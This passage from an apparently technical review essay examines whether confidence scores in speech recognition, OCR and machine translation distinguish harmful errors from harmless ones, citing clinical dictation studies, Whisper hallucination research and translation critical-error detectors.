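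Jeffrey's proposal also depends on users getting a number they can act on. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which they must report results. Form also matters for confidence scores, because an interface that only underlines doubtful words has already applied a threshold. Whoever set that threshold at 0.9 decided for users that an error is ten times as bad as a review, and the nurse and the clerk see the same underlining.

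Even an interface that shows a confidence score may not show the probability the user needs. In Jeffrey's example, the probability is for the hypothesis that matters, that the vaccine contains no active virus. A word's confidence score is the probability that the word is exactly right, so it doesn't distinguish a lost plural from a wrong dose. The nurse and the clerk would both be better off with separate probabilities, say 0.970 that the phrase is right, 0.028 that it is wrong in a harmless way and 0.002 that the dose is different. The nurse's expected cost of accepting the phrase unchecked is then 0.028 × 1 + 0.002 × 100 = 0.228. This is below the review cost of 0.5, so the nurse can accept the dose without checking it, although it looked worth checking at the start of this calculation.

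Reporting a separate probability for each kind of error lets users decide how much each kind matters, as Jeffrey wanted, and is probably the better design for any output with more than one kind of reader. It still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide which errors count as harmless before a system can estimate how likely they are. A patient who reads a translated instruction without knowing the original language can't make that decision alone.

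## Measurements on speech recognition output

Neither of two recent speech recognition studies compares confidence scores between harmful and harmless errors. Kuhn and colleagues measured the scores but did not grade errors by harm, which Ellis and colleagues did without analysing scores. The rest of the evidence is indirect and concerns how often errors are harmful, which errors are hard to notice, and whether scores can be used to detect sentences that recognisers invent.

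### How often errors are harmful

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) gives a base rate for clinically significant errors in medical dictation, though the data are old. The study covered 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. The software made 8,161 errors in 110,180 words, or 7.4 per 100 words. Two physicians judged 468 of these errors (5.7%), spread over 138 notes, to be clinically significant. This meant that an error could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through something like a billing mistake.

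In one note, "Rapamune 4 mg", a drug for transplant patients, became "Verapamil 4 mg", a heart drug. In another, a patient who "disagreed" with a recommendation became one who "did agree" with it. In a third, the doctor listed four allergies, and the software kept only the last.

Recognisers have improved since then. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports a word error rate of about 4.4% for the best systems on a public leaderboard. The 5.7% figure may also be out of date, because newer recognisers may not have reduced harmful and harmless errors at the same rate.

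Professional transcriptionists edited the notes before the doctors signed them. Clinically significant errors fell from 468 to 41 (9% of the original number), and other errors fell from 7,693 to 420 (5%), although the transcriptionists may have introduced some of the remaining errors. In one case, a doctor prescribed oxycodone every four hours "PRN" (only when needed), but the software dropped "PRN" and the error remained in the signed note.

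Comparing harmful with harmless errors takes a lot of grading because so few errors are harmful. At a rate of 5.7%, grading 1,000 errors yields about 57 harmful ones. If a confidence threshold flags about half of those, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points, so a researcher could easily miss a real difference of ten points. With the 468 errors that Zhou and colleagues collected, the margin would be less than 5 points, but their study measured the number and type of errors, not the software's confidence.

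### Nine recognisers

Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine speech recognisers and compared the resulting 810 transcripts with correct ones word by word, ignoring differences in capital letters, punctuation and contractions. They then flagged every word whose confidence score was below a threshold and calculated precision, the share of flagged words that were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong words that were flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

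| Recogniser | Word error rate | Average score | Best threshold (average) | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Deepgram | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| IBM | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
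| Rev AI | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| SpeechText.AI | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Whisper | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.87, precision is only about a half because wrong words are rare. Suppose a transcript of 1,000 words contains 80 wrong ones and the scores perform like Whisper's. The threshold flags 43 of the errors and misses 37. It also flags 47 of the 920 correct words, which is only 5% of them but more than half of the 90 words the editor sees underlined.

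Even these figures overstate how well a threshold would work in practice, because Kuhn and colleagues picked the one that gave the highest F1 for each transcript, which is only possible after someone has corrected the transcript. The best threshold also varied widely. For Whisper it averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a developer who fixed it at 0.70 would often be far from the best value.

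Kuhn and colleagues counted every wrong word equally, so their results don't show whether the threshold flagged harmful errors more often than harmless ones. If about 6% of the 80 errors are harmful, as in the dictation study, there are five of them. The threshold could flag all five and 38 of the 75 harmless errors, or none of the five and 43 of the harmless ones. Overall recall is 54% either way, so the table wouldn't distinguish a system that would be excellent for a hospital from one that would be dangerous there.

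Recall also leaves out deleted words, which have no score. Deletions made up 35% of the software's errors in the dictation study and 37% in the study by Harrington and colleagues. If a similar share applied here, a recall of 54% on words with scores would mean catching about 35% of all errors. The three lost allergies and the lost "PRN" are all deletions. Kuhn and colleagues mention that other researchers have tried to build scores that take deletions into account.

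### Highlighting for 36 editors

Developers have proposed underlining doubtful words for people who correct transcripts and for deaf readers of captions. Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on 36 native German speakers, all students or researchers. Each participant corrected three Whisper transcripts while the audio played, and could not replay it. The transcripts had word error rates of about 6%. One version had no highlighting, another underlined about 4% of the words using a balanced threshold, and the third underlined between 13% and 21% using a threshold of 0.99.

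Highlighting made no measurable difference to how much participants reduced the word error rate. They cut it by 47% on average without highlighting, 48% with the balanced threshold and 45% with the high one. Sixteen people commented on the highlighting. Ten found it irritating, and seven said they had started to ignore it.

The highlighting may still have changed which errors people corrected. With the balanced threshold, the odds that a participant changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was highlighted. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that highlighting drew attention to words as long as there wasn't too much of it. If that is right, participants probably corrected fewer of the other errors, since the total number corrected didn't rise. But the highlighted errors may have been more obvious ones that people would have fixed anyway.

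If highlighting shifts attention, its value depends on which errors it shifts attention to. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that highlighting made the transcripts safer, or less safe, while the error count stayed the same. The experiment also tested live correction of ordinary speech, whereas a doctor checking a note can replay the recording, although Kuhn and colleagues doubt that highlighting would do better there.

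### Errors that clinicians graded

Ellis and colleagues had two ophthalmologists grade the clinical impact of errors in 298 faulty transcripts of patients' speech, 123 from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 175 from mock consultations in general practice. The grades show how closely the number of errors tracks clinical impact, but they don't provide a base rate because the researchers left out perfect transcripts and deliberately added some with many errors.

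Ellis and colleagues found a weak link between word error rate and clinical impact. Kendall's tau, which compares how two scales order pairs of items, was 0.21, where 1 means the same order throughout and 0 means no relationship. In one mock consultation, the doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing up. The patient answered "not throat" and described something in the lips, but the recogniser transcribed "not throat" as "not so". The word error rate for that reply was 12%, and the clinicians graded the impact as significant because the transcript no longer ruled out a swollen throat. In another consultation, a patient asked about nausea said they had "been feeling fine", which the recogniser transcribed as "it's sitting fine". The word error rate was 33%, but the clinical impact was nil.

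This limits how well confidence scores can flag harmful errors if developers train them only to predict errors. A score that ranked these transcripts perfectly by word error rate would still have a correlation of only 0.21 with the clinicians' grades. The best automatic measure, a small language model that checks whether the system's transcript and the correct one imply each other, reached 0.42. It needs the correct transcript, so it can't serve as a confidence score for new recordings.

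Both recognisers in the study supplied confidence scores, which Ellis and colleagues gave to a language model to help it match pieces of transcript with what the patient had said. They did not compare the scores with the grades. They have published the grades for the mock consultations, so another team could run those recordings through a recogniser again and compare the two, at least for errors that recur. With 175 transcripts, most of them probably harmless, the comparison could detect only a large difference in scores.

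A bigger test might not need many more clinicians. Ellis and colleagues tuned a prompt for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade errors on the same three-step scale, and the tuning penalized it most for calling a significant error harmless. On 50 test cases, it matched the clinicians' agreed grades 90% of the time, while the clinicians' own first grades matched them 94% and 80% of the time. A model this accurate could grade the thousands of errors needed for a comparison with confidence scores, although 50 cases leave considerable doubt about how it handles rare, serious errors.

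Earlier, in *Evaluating and Improving Automatic Speech Recognition using Severity*, Whetten and Kennington (2023) proposed two automatic measures of error severity for simulated conversations between doctors and patients. One uses sentiment analysis, and the other uses text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. They also trained a recogniser that took severity into account, so developers can use severity to build a system as well as test it.

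Another approach is to grade kinds of information instead of individual errors. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each part of an instruction. The resulting weights were 1 for call signs, runways and altitudes, 0.4 for speeds and radio frequencies, and 0.2 for the name of the next controller. The study used these weights to test language models that interpret written instructions. One of its scores falls sharply when a model loses any important part of an instruction. A model that turns "flight level 240" into "250" gets 0.02 out of 1, and one that names the wrong controller gets 0.39. This score had a correlation of 0.68 with controllers' ratings of the outputs, compared with 0.44 for a standard accuracy measure.

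These weights would work as severity tiers for errors in a transcript, but they don't show whether recognisers give lower confidence scores to wrong altitudes than to wrong controllers.

### Errors that read well

The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone notices it. In one dictated note that Zhou and colleagues checked, "lamotrigine therapy" became "layman will try therapy". A reader can see that mistake at once, but "Verapamil 4 mg" looks like a normal prescription.

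Harrington and colleagues measured how common such plausible errors are. They used CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, to transcribe five minutes of relaxed conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Substitutions made up 59% of the 1,341 errors. Of these substitutions, 88.5% lost the original meaning, yet 50.6% made sense in context. In 26.5% of substitutions, the output made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said but meant something else, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

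It takes much less for an error to lose the meaning of a sentence than to do harm. In one example, "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that", and whether this matters depends on the conversation. The 88.5% is therefore not comparable with the 5.7% from the dictation study, but it does suggest that harmful errors can be hard to spot among many sentences that read well.

Listening to the recording may not expose transcription errors, because people who read a transcript while they listen tend to hear what they have just read. Harrington and colleagues had this trouble themselves, missing several errors in their first rounds of correction although all three are trained in language analysis. They also mention a pilot study in which fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

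Recognisers may also assign higher confidence scores to plausible errors, but this is an inference, because Harrington and colleagues reported no confidence scores. A recogniser searches for a sequence of words that fits both the sounds and the usual patterns of the language. "Verapamil 4 mg" fits those patterns and "layman will try therapy" does not, so the recogniser should give the first a higher probability. If so, the scores would be least useful for the errors that readers are most likely to miss.

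Plausible errors might instead receive lower confidence scores than nonsensical ones. When two words both fit the sentence and sound alike, as "did" and "didn't" do, the recogniser may split the probability between them, which lowers the chosen word's score. A nonsensical error may have no strong competitor. Which effect is larger probably varies with the recogniser and the audio quality. Researchers could test this by adding the recogniser's word probabilities to a set of errors like this one and comparing plausible substitutions with nonsensical ones.

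The recogniser also rarely indicated that speech was unintelligible. Harrington and colleagues found 69 passages that they considered unintelligible, and the recogniser produced words for 57 of them. It left out the other 12 without marking the gaps. In one recording it skipped eleven seconds of speech, about 50 words.

### Hallucinations and Whisper's own checks

Recognisers sometimes output fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Whisper, the OpenAI system behind many transcription products, is the best-studied case. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio, and nobody checked all the accompanying text by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, explain that some recordings of silence, noise or music came with unrelated text, so the model learned to produce text for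 audio without speech.

Much of this text is recognisable as video captions. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 audio files without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" accounted for a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" for another tenth. A few were obscene or threatening. The same recording led to different words when the researchers cut it to a different length, so the sound itself did not determine the text.

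Stock phrases like these are mostly harmless, but hallucinations in transcripts of real speech can be worse. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, *Careless Whisper*. About 1% of the transcriptions in that study contained content that was not in the audio, and roughly 38% of those, or about four transcriptions in every thousand, included potentially harmful or misleading statements. Hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity.

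The 38% is far above the 5.7% for dictation errors. The definitions of harm differ, so the comparison is rough, but hallucinations seem much more dangerous than the average mistake. They are a useful partial test because, if confidence scores tended to flag harmful errors, we might expect them to be good at flagging hallucinations.

Whisper calculates three numbers that could help distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. The first is the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote. The second is the compression ratio, which is the length of the text divided by its compressed length. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio suggests that the model is repeating itself. The third is the no-speech probability, which the model gives to a special marker meaning that the audio contains no speech. If the numbers are poor, Whisper tries again with more randomness in its choice of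 words. It can also discard a passage as non-speech.

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested the three built-in numbers on Whisper transcripts of real speech from company earnings calls. Human annotators had marked 858 of 3,611 transcripts as containing hallucinations. A simple classifier using only the three numbers reached an F1 of 23.6%. Flagging every transcript would have scored higher, with an F1 of about 39% (24% precision and 100% recall).

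That result is poor, but it doesn't prove that the numbers contain no information. F1 depends on the classifier's cut-off, and a classifier trained mostly on clean transcripts may flag very few. An AUROC would have helped distinguish a bad cut-off from a bad ranking, but Jasiński and colleagues don't report one for the built-in numbers. They conclude that the numbers fail to distinguish hallucinations from transcripts that merely come from poor audio.

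In the version of Whisper's filter that Aparin and colleagues studied, a passage is discarded only if its no-speech probability is high and its average log-probability is low. Hallucinated text often has a low no-speech probability and a high average log-probability, so the filter keeps it. More capable recognisers don't necessarily have more reliable checks. In the same study's tests on sounds without speech, 73% of clips got past the filter in a small version of Whisper and 87% in a large one. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used other recordings and a different rule for counting hallucinations, and also found the larger model worse on one set of environmental sounds. It produced text for 44% of the clips, compared with 24% for the small one.

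Whisper's internal computations contain enough information to catch many hallucinations. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small network on the values Whisper computes while it chooses each word. The network needed no correct transcript and reached an F1 of 62.1%, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 67%. It did much better than Whisper's own numbers because it was trained on annotators' labels marking the errors to look for.

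It and two other detectors all caught the same 39% of the hallucinations, mainly invented phrases of several words. They all missed the same 12%, nearly all of them single inserted words such as "was" or "the". An invented phrase can more easily contain a harmful claim than an extra "the" can, so these detectors may well catch harmful hallucinations more often than harmless ones. This too is an inference, because Jasiński and colleagues did not grade harm, and an invented "not" would be a serious exception, since it is also a single short word.

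Editing a model's internal values can improve the no-speech score itself. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a pattern in these values that distinguishes non-speech clips that set off hallucinations from those that don't, and removed it while Whisper was running. Averaged over their tests, the share of non-speech clips with invented text fell from 31% to 2%, or to 4% if they made the change only when Whisper already rated a clip as likely to contain no speech. With the second method, Whisper wrongly rejected between 0.4% and 10% of recordings of real speech, depending on the model and the recordings, which deleted everything said in them. In a clinic, losing a patient's answer about their throat would be worse than keeping a stray "thank you", so Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful passages and marking them for review.

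A simpler remedy for hallucinations that start in silence or noise is to remove those stretches before transcription. Barański and colleagues mixed speech with other sounds and found signs of hallucination in 21% of the transcripts. When they used a separate program to detect speech first, the figure was 0.2%. Such a program can't help with words that Whisper invents while someone is talking.

### When an average covers a missing drug

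The average log-probability also gives a single doubtful token less weight as the passage gets longer, and this would be true even if every token's probability were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.99, and the tenth, a dose, has 0.30. The average log-probability is −0.13, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.88 per token. If the passage had 50 tokens and the other 49 each had a probability of 0.99, the typical probability would be 0.97.

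Average confidence scores are quite useful for judging a whole transcript. In tests by Kuhn and colleagues, transcripts with lower average scores tended to have more errors for all nine recognisers, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.88 in absolute value. A company could rely on these averages to choose which recordings to transcribe again, but they don't show whether a particular word, such as the dose a nurse needs, is correct.

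In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Jayaraman (2026) tested a program that reads prescriptions from photographs. It recognises printed and handwritten text instead of speech, but averages its confidence scores in much the same way. If the average over all the characters it has read is below 0.87, the program asks the user for a new photograph. The test used 49 photographs of 15 made-up prescriptions. In 15 of the photographs, the program found no line that looked like a prescription for a drug, but 11 of those 15 still passed the confidence check.

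A page might have 380 characters of printed headings, addresses and advice, which the program reads with a confidence of 0.95, and a drug line of 20 characters. If the drug line has a confidence of 0.30, the page average is 0.92. Even at a confidence of 0, the average would be 0.90 and the page would pass. If the program misses the line entirely, those 20 characters aren't counted and the average rises to 0.95. Missing the most important line on the page therefore gives a better score than reading it badly. Similarly, a speech transcript would score better if the recogniser dropped a mumbled dose than if it transcribed the dose with low confidence.

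Jayaraman compared the average with a simpler check that accepts a page only if the program has found at least one drug line. With the average, the drug name was unreadable on 42% of accepted pages, and the program rejected 22% of the pages on which it was readable. With the simpler check, the figures were 21% and 0%. The sample was small and came from one person's handwriting, Jayaraman designed the check after looking at the photographs, and the uncertainty ranges for both improvements reach zero. But the check uses the part of the page where a misreading could hurt someone, and it needs no confidence score.

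Using the average also caused the program to reject good pages. Jayaraman later replaced the language model and other parts of the program but kept the threshold of 0.87. The new version missed 25 of the 45 handwritten medicines in the photographs, counting each medicine once per photograph. It had read the names of 21 of those 25 correctly but then rejected the pages they were on because the average was too low.

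## Measurements on translations with graded and planted errors

Translation researchers have compared a model's confidence on its worst errors with its confidence on lesser ones, which the speech studies have not done. Confidence falls when a translation has nothing to do with the original. But a missing "not" or a wrong number can be more dangerous, and is much harder to detect from the same score.

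### Confidence on hallucinated translations

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether a translation model is less confident when it hallucinates. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of the translation's tokens. They trained a German–English model and ran it on about 1.3 million clean sentences it had not seen in training. Hallucinations are too rare to find by random sampling, so the researchers drew 3,415 translations from those that various detection methods had scored worst. Professional translators judged 2,048 of these correct, 1,073 to contain ordinary errors and 294 to be hallucinations.

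Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, meaning nothing in the English came from the German. For example, a sentence about opening the windows and admiring the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 were strongly detached, meaning a fragment of the original survived. In one, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a remark about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. The other 86 were oscillatory, meaning the model repeated itself.

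For each method, Guerreiro and colleagues flagged the 0.4% of translations with the worst scores. Log-probability found more hallucinations than any other method that works without a human reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with both the source and a reference. Log-probability detected both detached types well but was weaker on oscillatory hallucinations, probably because a model that has started repeating a phrase gives the repeated tokens high probabilities.

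COMET-QE, the version of COMET that needs no reference, missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations, although it was good at finding ordinary errors. When Guerreiro and colleagues kept only the translations that both COMET-QE and log-probability had flagged, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had found. They suggest that the training data for quality estimation systems has too few very bad translations for the systems to learn how to score them.

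Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested a different internal signal on the same model and translations. A translation model generates each token based on the source sentence and the tokens it has already generated. For each output token, Dale and colleagues added up how much the source tokens contributed to its computation, then averaged these totals over the translation. The source's average share should be low if the model has largely stopped relying on the source.

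They also tried LaBSE, a separate model that measures how close two sentences in different languages are in meaning. The table gives precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations.

| Method | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 13.9% | 0.94 | 31.0% |
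| Source contribution | 0.85 | 12.5% | 0.99 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.70 | 14.2% | 0.66 | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 25.9% | 0.99 | 70.3% |

To catch 90 fully detached hallucinations, an editor would have to read about 290 translations flagged by log-probability or 134 flagged by source contribution. The claim that source contribution is twice as accurate on the most severe type is based on this difference. Source contribution was no better than log-probability on hallucinations in general. Dale and colleagues think this is because the score averages over all the tokens, so it works best when nearly all of them are hallucinated. Neither internal score was impressive at this threshold, since flagging translations at random from this collection would give a precision of about 9%.

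Dale and colleagues also plotted log-probabilities by type of error. Ordinary errors scored much like correct translations, while fully detached hallucinations scored clearly lower. A threshold set to catch these hallucinations therefore flags a far larger share of them than of ordinary errors. If full detachment from the source counts as harmful, this is evidence that confidence scores can flag harmful errors differently from harmless ones.

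That assumption is doubtful. A patient who finds a sentence about friendly staff in a medicine leaflet will probably realise that something has gone wrong. The ordinary errors include mistranslated names and dates, and translations that omit part of the original. Some of these would be more dangerous because nobody would notice them, and the model's confidence barely fell on them. The recall figures are also somewhat inflated, because the collection would have excluded any hallucination that every detection method scored as a good translation.

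The explanation based on source contribution is less secure than the detection results. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations in an English–Chinese model by misspelling words, changing capital letters or inserting a random token. The source contributed slightly more to these hallucinations than to the model's normal translations. The hallucinations differed in that the model relied on a few source tokens and kept relying on the same ones from one output word to the next. Xu and colleagues measured contributions differently, and provoked hallucinations may differ from natural ones, so the two findings can both be right. But low source contribution may not mark hallucinations in every system.

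The 2022 results are now mainly of historical interest. The German–English model had about 77 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Guerreiro and colleagues left translation systems built on large pretrained models to later research. Evidence from stronger systems comes from separate quality estimators, and it suggests that errors become harder to detect as translation improves. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, examined English–German translations from a 2023 competition. A quality estimator based on a language model had an AUROC of 0.83 for finding passages with errors in the output of a low-ranked translation system, but only 0.69 for GPT-4, the top-ranked one. Better systems presumably make fewer errors that are easy to detect.

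### One wrong word in a sentence average

One doubtful word barely lowers a sentence's average log-probability, in translations as in transcripts. Harmless doubt between equally good wordings lowers it too. The table below shows four invented translations of 20 tokens each, and its last column converts the average log-probability back into a typical probability per token.

| Translation | Token probabilities | Average log-probability | Typical probability |
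|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 20 at 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Correct, with several possible wordings | 15 at 0.95, 5 at 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.85 |
| Wrong number | 19 at 0.95, 1 at 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| Correct, with one obvious wording | 20 at 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

A threshold of 0.80 catches only the hallucination. To catch the wrong number, an editor would have to raise the threshold above 0.90, which would also flag the correct translation that could be worded several ways. The wrong number lowered the score by only 0.05, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.30. A missing "not" is even harder to catch, because any doubt about it would have to appear in the probability of the next word.

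Looking at the least probable token would put the wrong number first in this example, but in practice word-level scores have done poorly at finding changes of meaning. In *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, Sible and Chiang (2025) built an English–German translator for people who can't read German. It highlights the English words it may have mistranslated so the user can rephrase them. To test it, they had GPT-4o list the single-word errors that significantly changed the meaning, such as "rasch" (quickly) for "leisurely".

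Sible and Chiang compared two kinds of confidence score. The first assigned the probabilities of the German words to the matching English words. The second measured how much the probability of the whole translation would change if the model's internal representation of an English word changed slightly. A word counts as uncertain if the effect is large. At its best threshold, the second score reached an F1 of 0.19, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for two versions of the first.

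An F1 of 0.19 is very low. If the system caught 40% of the mistranslated words, about seven of every eight words it highlighted would be false alarms. The score is low partly because such errors are rare, which lowers F1 for any method. Sible and Chiang also grouped minor errors with correct words, so their figures don't show whether the model was less sure of serious mistranslations than of minor ones.

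Quality metrics have a similar weakness. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) planted four kinds of error in Chinese–English translations: changed negations, changed numbers, changed names and invented phrases. They checked which words most influenced the scores from two metrics, COMET and UniTE. Invented phrases were the easiest to trace for both metrics. COMET did worse on the small errors, possibly because it processes the translation and the reference separately before comparing them. A network that condenses each sentence into a list of values can produce nearly the same list for two sentences that differ only in a number.

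### Scores on minor, major and critical errors

A separate system that judges finished translations can account for the severity of errors through its training labels or its design. Such a system would be useful to a hospital, but it would not show whether the translation model's own confidence reflects severity.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed such a system for English speakers who have to decide whether to share a translation they can't read. It works in four steps:

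1. A language model extracts the facts in the English text and writes questions about them, usually three or four per passage.
2. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
3. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
4. The system compares the two answers by the words they share and averages the results into a score between 0 and 1.

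If "twice a day" in the original becomes "twice a week" in the back-translation, the answers to "How often should patients take the tablet?" will differ and the score will fall.

Ki and colleagues reported average scores for biomedical translations in which professional translators had graded natural errors on the MQM scale. They classed each passage by its worst error. The average was 0.736 for passages with only neutral remarks, 0.720 for minor errors, 0.700 for major errors and 0.688 for critical ones. The average fell as the errors became more severe, as it should, and the order was the same with four other ways of comparing answers.

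The gap of 0.032 between minor and critical errors is too small for a useful threshold. With an average of 3.4 questions per passage, one completely different answer lowers the score by about 0.29, which is nine times the gap. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold that flagged 30% of the passages with minor errors would flag 36% of those with critical errors and 27% of those with only neutral remarks. That standard deviation is a guess, but a plausible one for an average of so few answers.

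AskQE looks better in another test by Ki and colleagues, which simulated deciding whether to accept or reject each translation. The correct decision was to accept passages with nothing worse than a minor error and reject the rest. AskQE decided correctly 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the next best method. But accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a critical error and rejecting a harmless passage, and the test did not distinguish major errors from critical ones.

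Back-translation may also hide the errors that matter. Ki and colleagues expected that a good back-translator might add errors but would rarely conceal them. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) tested this by planting errors in translated operator manuals for farm machinery. With an ordinary back-translator, 94% of obligations weakened from "must" to "should" were still visible in the English. After Oksanen trained the back-translator on manuals from the same manufacturer, only 30% were visible. It had learned that such instructions normally use "must" and restored the word, even though the translation still had "should". The standard measures of translation quality rose at the same time.

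A quality score can also have its own confidence estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation*, Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues (2021) ran COMET 100 times on each translation, switching off a random 10% of the values in parts of the network each time. The spread of the 100 scores estimates how uncertain COMET's score is. For one bad Russian translation, the usual COMET score was 0.586, whereas human raters gave it −0.815. Their method gave a range from −0.92 to 1.22, which does include the human rating.

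Glushkova and colleagues used the spread to estimate the probability that a translation's quality was below a chosen limit. They then tried to find the 2% of English–German passages with the most MQM error points for their length. Ranking by this probability found somewhat more of them than ranking by the plain COMET score. The gain makes sense because a passage with a mediocre score is more likely to be terrible if its spread is wide. However, the worst 2% included passages with many small errors as well as passages with one dangerous error.

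Garland and Berger came closer to a direct test of severity by using two cut-offs on the 2023 competition data. A passage counted as bad under the strict cut-off if it had any error, and under the looser one if it had at least 5 MQM points, which takes one major error or about five minor ones. The better quality estimators had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.83 with the strict cut-off, and Garland and Berger describe the results for the looser one as very similar.

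That similarity suggests that the scores reflect how severe the errors are. If a quality estimator scored minor and major errors alike, its AUROC should fall under the looser cut-off, because passages with minor errors would count as acceptable but score no higher than the bad ones. In one Chinese–English set, 799 of 1,177 passages contained an error and the best estimator had an AUROC of 0.72. If half of the 799 had only minor errors, a score that ignored severity would drop to an AUROC of about 0.61. If the AUROC really did stay near 0.72, the estimator must have given lower scores to the worse passages.

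This is fair evidence that quality estimators are somewhat sensitive to severity, in the MQM sense of changed meaning. It would be stronger with the figures for the looser cut-off and a direct comparison of major and minor errors. Part of the effect may also come from the number of errors, since a passage with five minor errors gets a low score because it has more of them.

### Detectors for critical errors

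Other researchers train systems to detect only whether a translation contains a critical error. WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation, added this task in 2021. Oksanen describes critical errors in this task as changes of meaning with consequences for health, safety, legal position or money, such as a removed negation or a wrong number. The English–German data consisted of comments by Wikipedia users, and three people labelled each translation. By majority vote, about 28% of the training examples contained a critical error.

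The organisers scored detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a detector's verdicts match the true labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. With TP as the errors caught, FN as the errors missed, FP as the false alarms and TN as the good translations left alone,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

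A detector that passes every translation would be right 72% of the time on data like these, but this measure, unlike accuracy, would give it no credit.

The best English–German system in 2021 scored about 0.55. For example, in 1,000 translations with 280 critical errors, a detector that caught 190 errors, missed 90 and raised 90 false alarms would have a coefficient of (190 × 630 − 90 × 90) / (280 × 720), or about 0.55. A system at this level could therefore miss about a third of the critical errors, and about a third of its warnings could be false.

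Natural critical errors are hard to collect, so many researchers plant them. They change one detail in a correct translation and test whether a detector flags the error. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, took English sentences from official British guidance and question-and-answer websites and translated them into German with the commercial system DeepL. GPT-4o then planted one error in half of the translations by corrupting a name, changing a number, reversing a negation or sentiment, altering a safety phrase or adding abuse. The test set has 500 sentences with errors, 100 of each kind, and 500 without.

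Chopra and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how obvious each error in the test set was and how severe, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (a critical reversal of meaning). Obviousness had little relation to severity, so a subtle error could be serious. The ratings might help researchers compare detectors on mild and severe errors, but GPT-4o was instructed to avoid 1 and 5 unless clearly justified and to use 2 to 4 generously, which blurs the difference between a serious error and a critical one.

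In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026), the same team compared detectors on this test set and on development data from the 2021 and 2022 competitions. The table gives the Matthews correlation for some of the detectors. XLM-R is an older type of language model that classifies text rather than generating it.

| Detector | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
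| XLM-R-large, trained on the task | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
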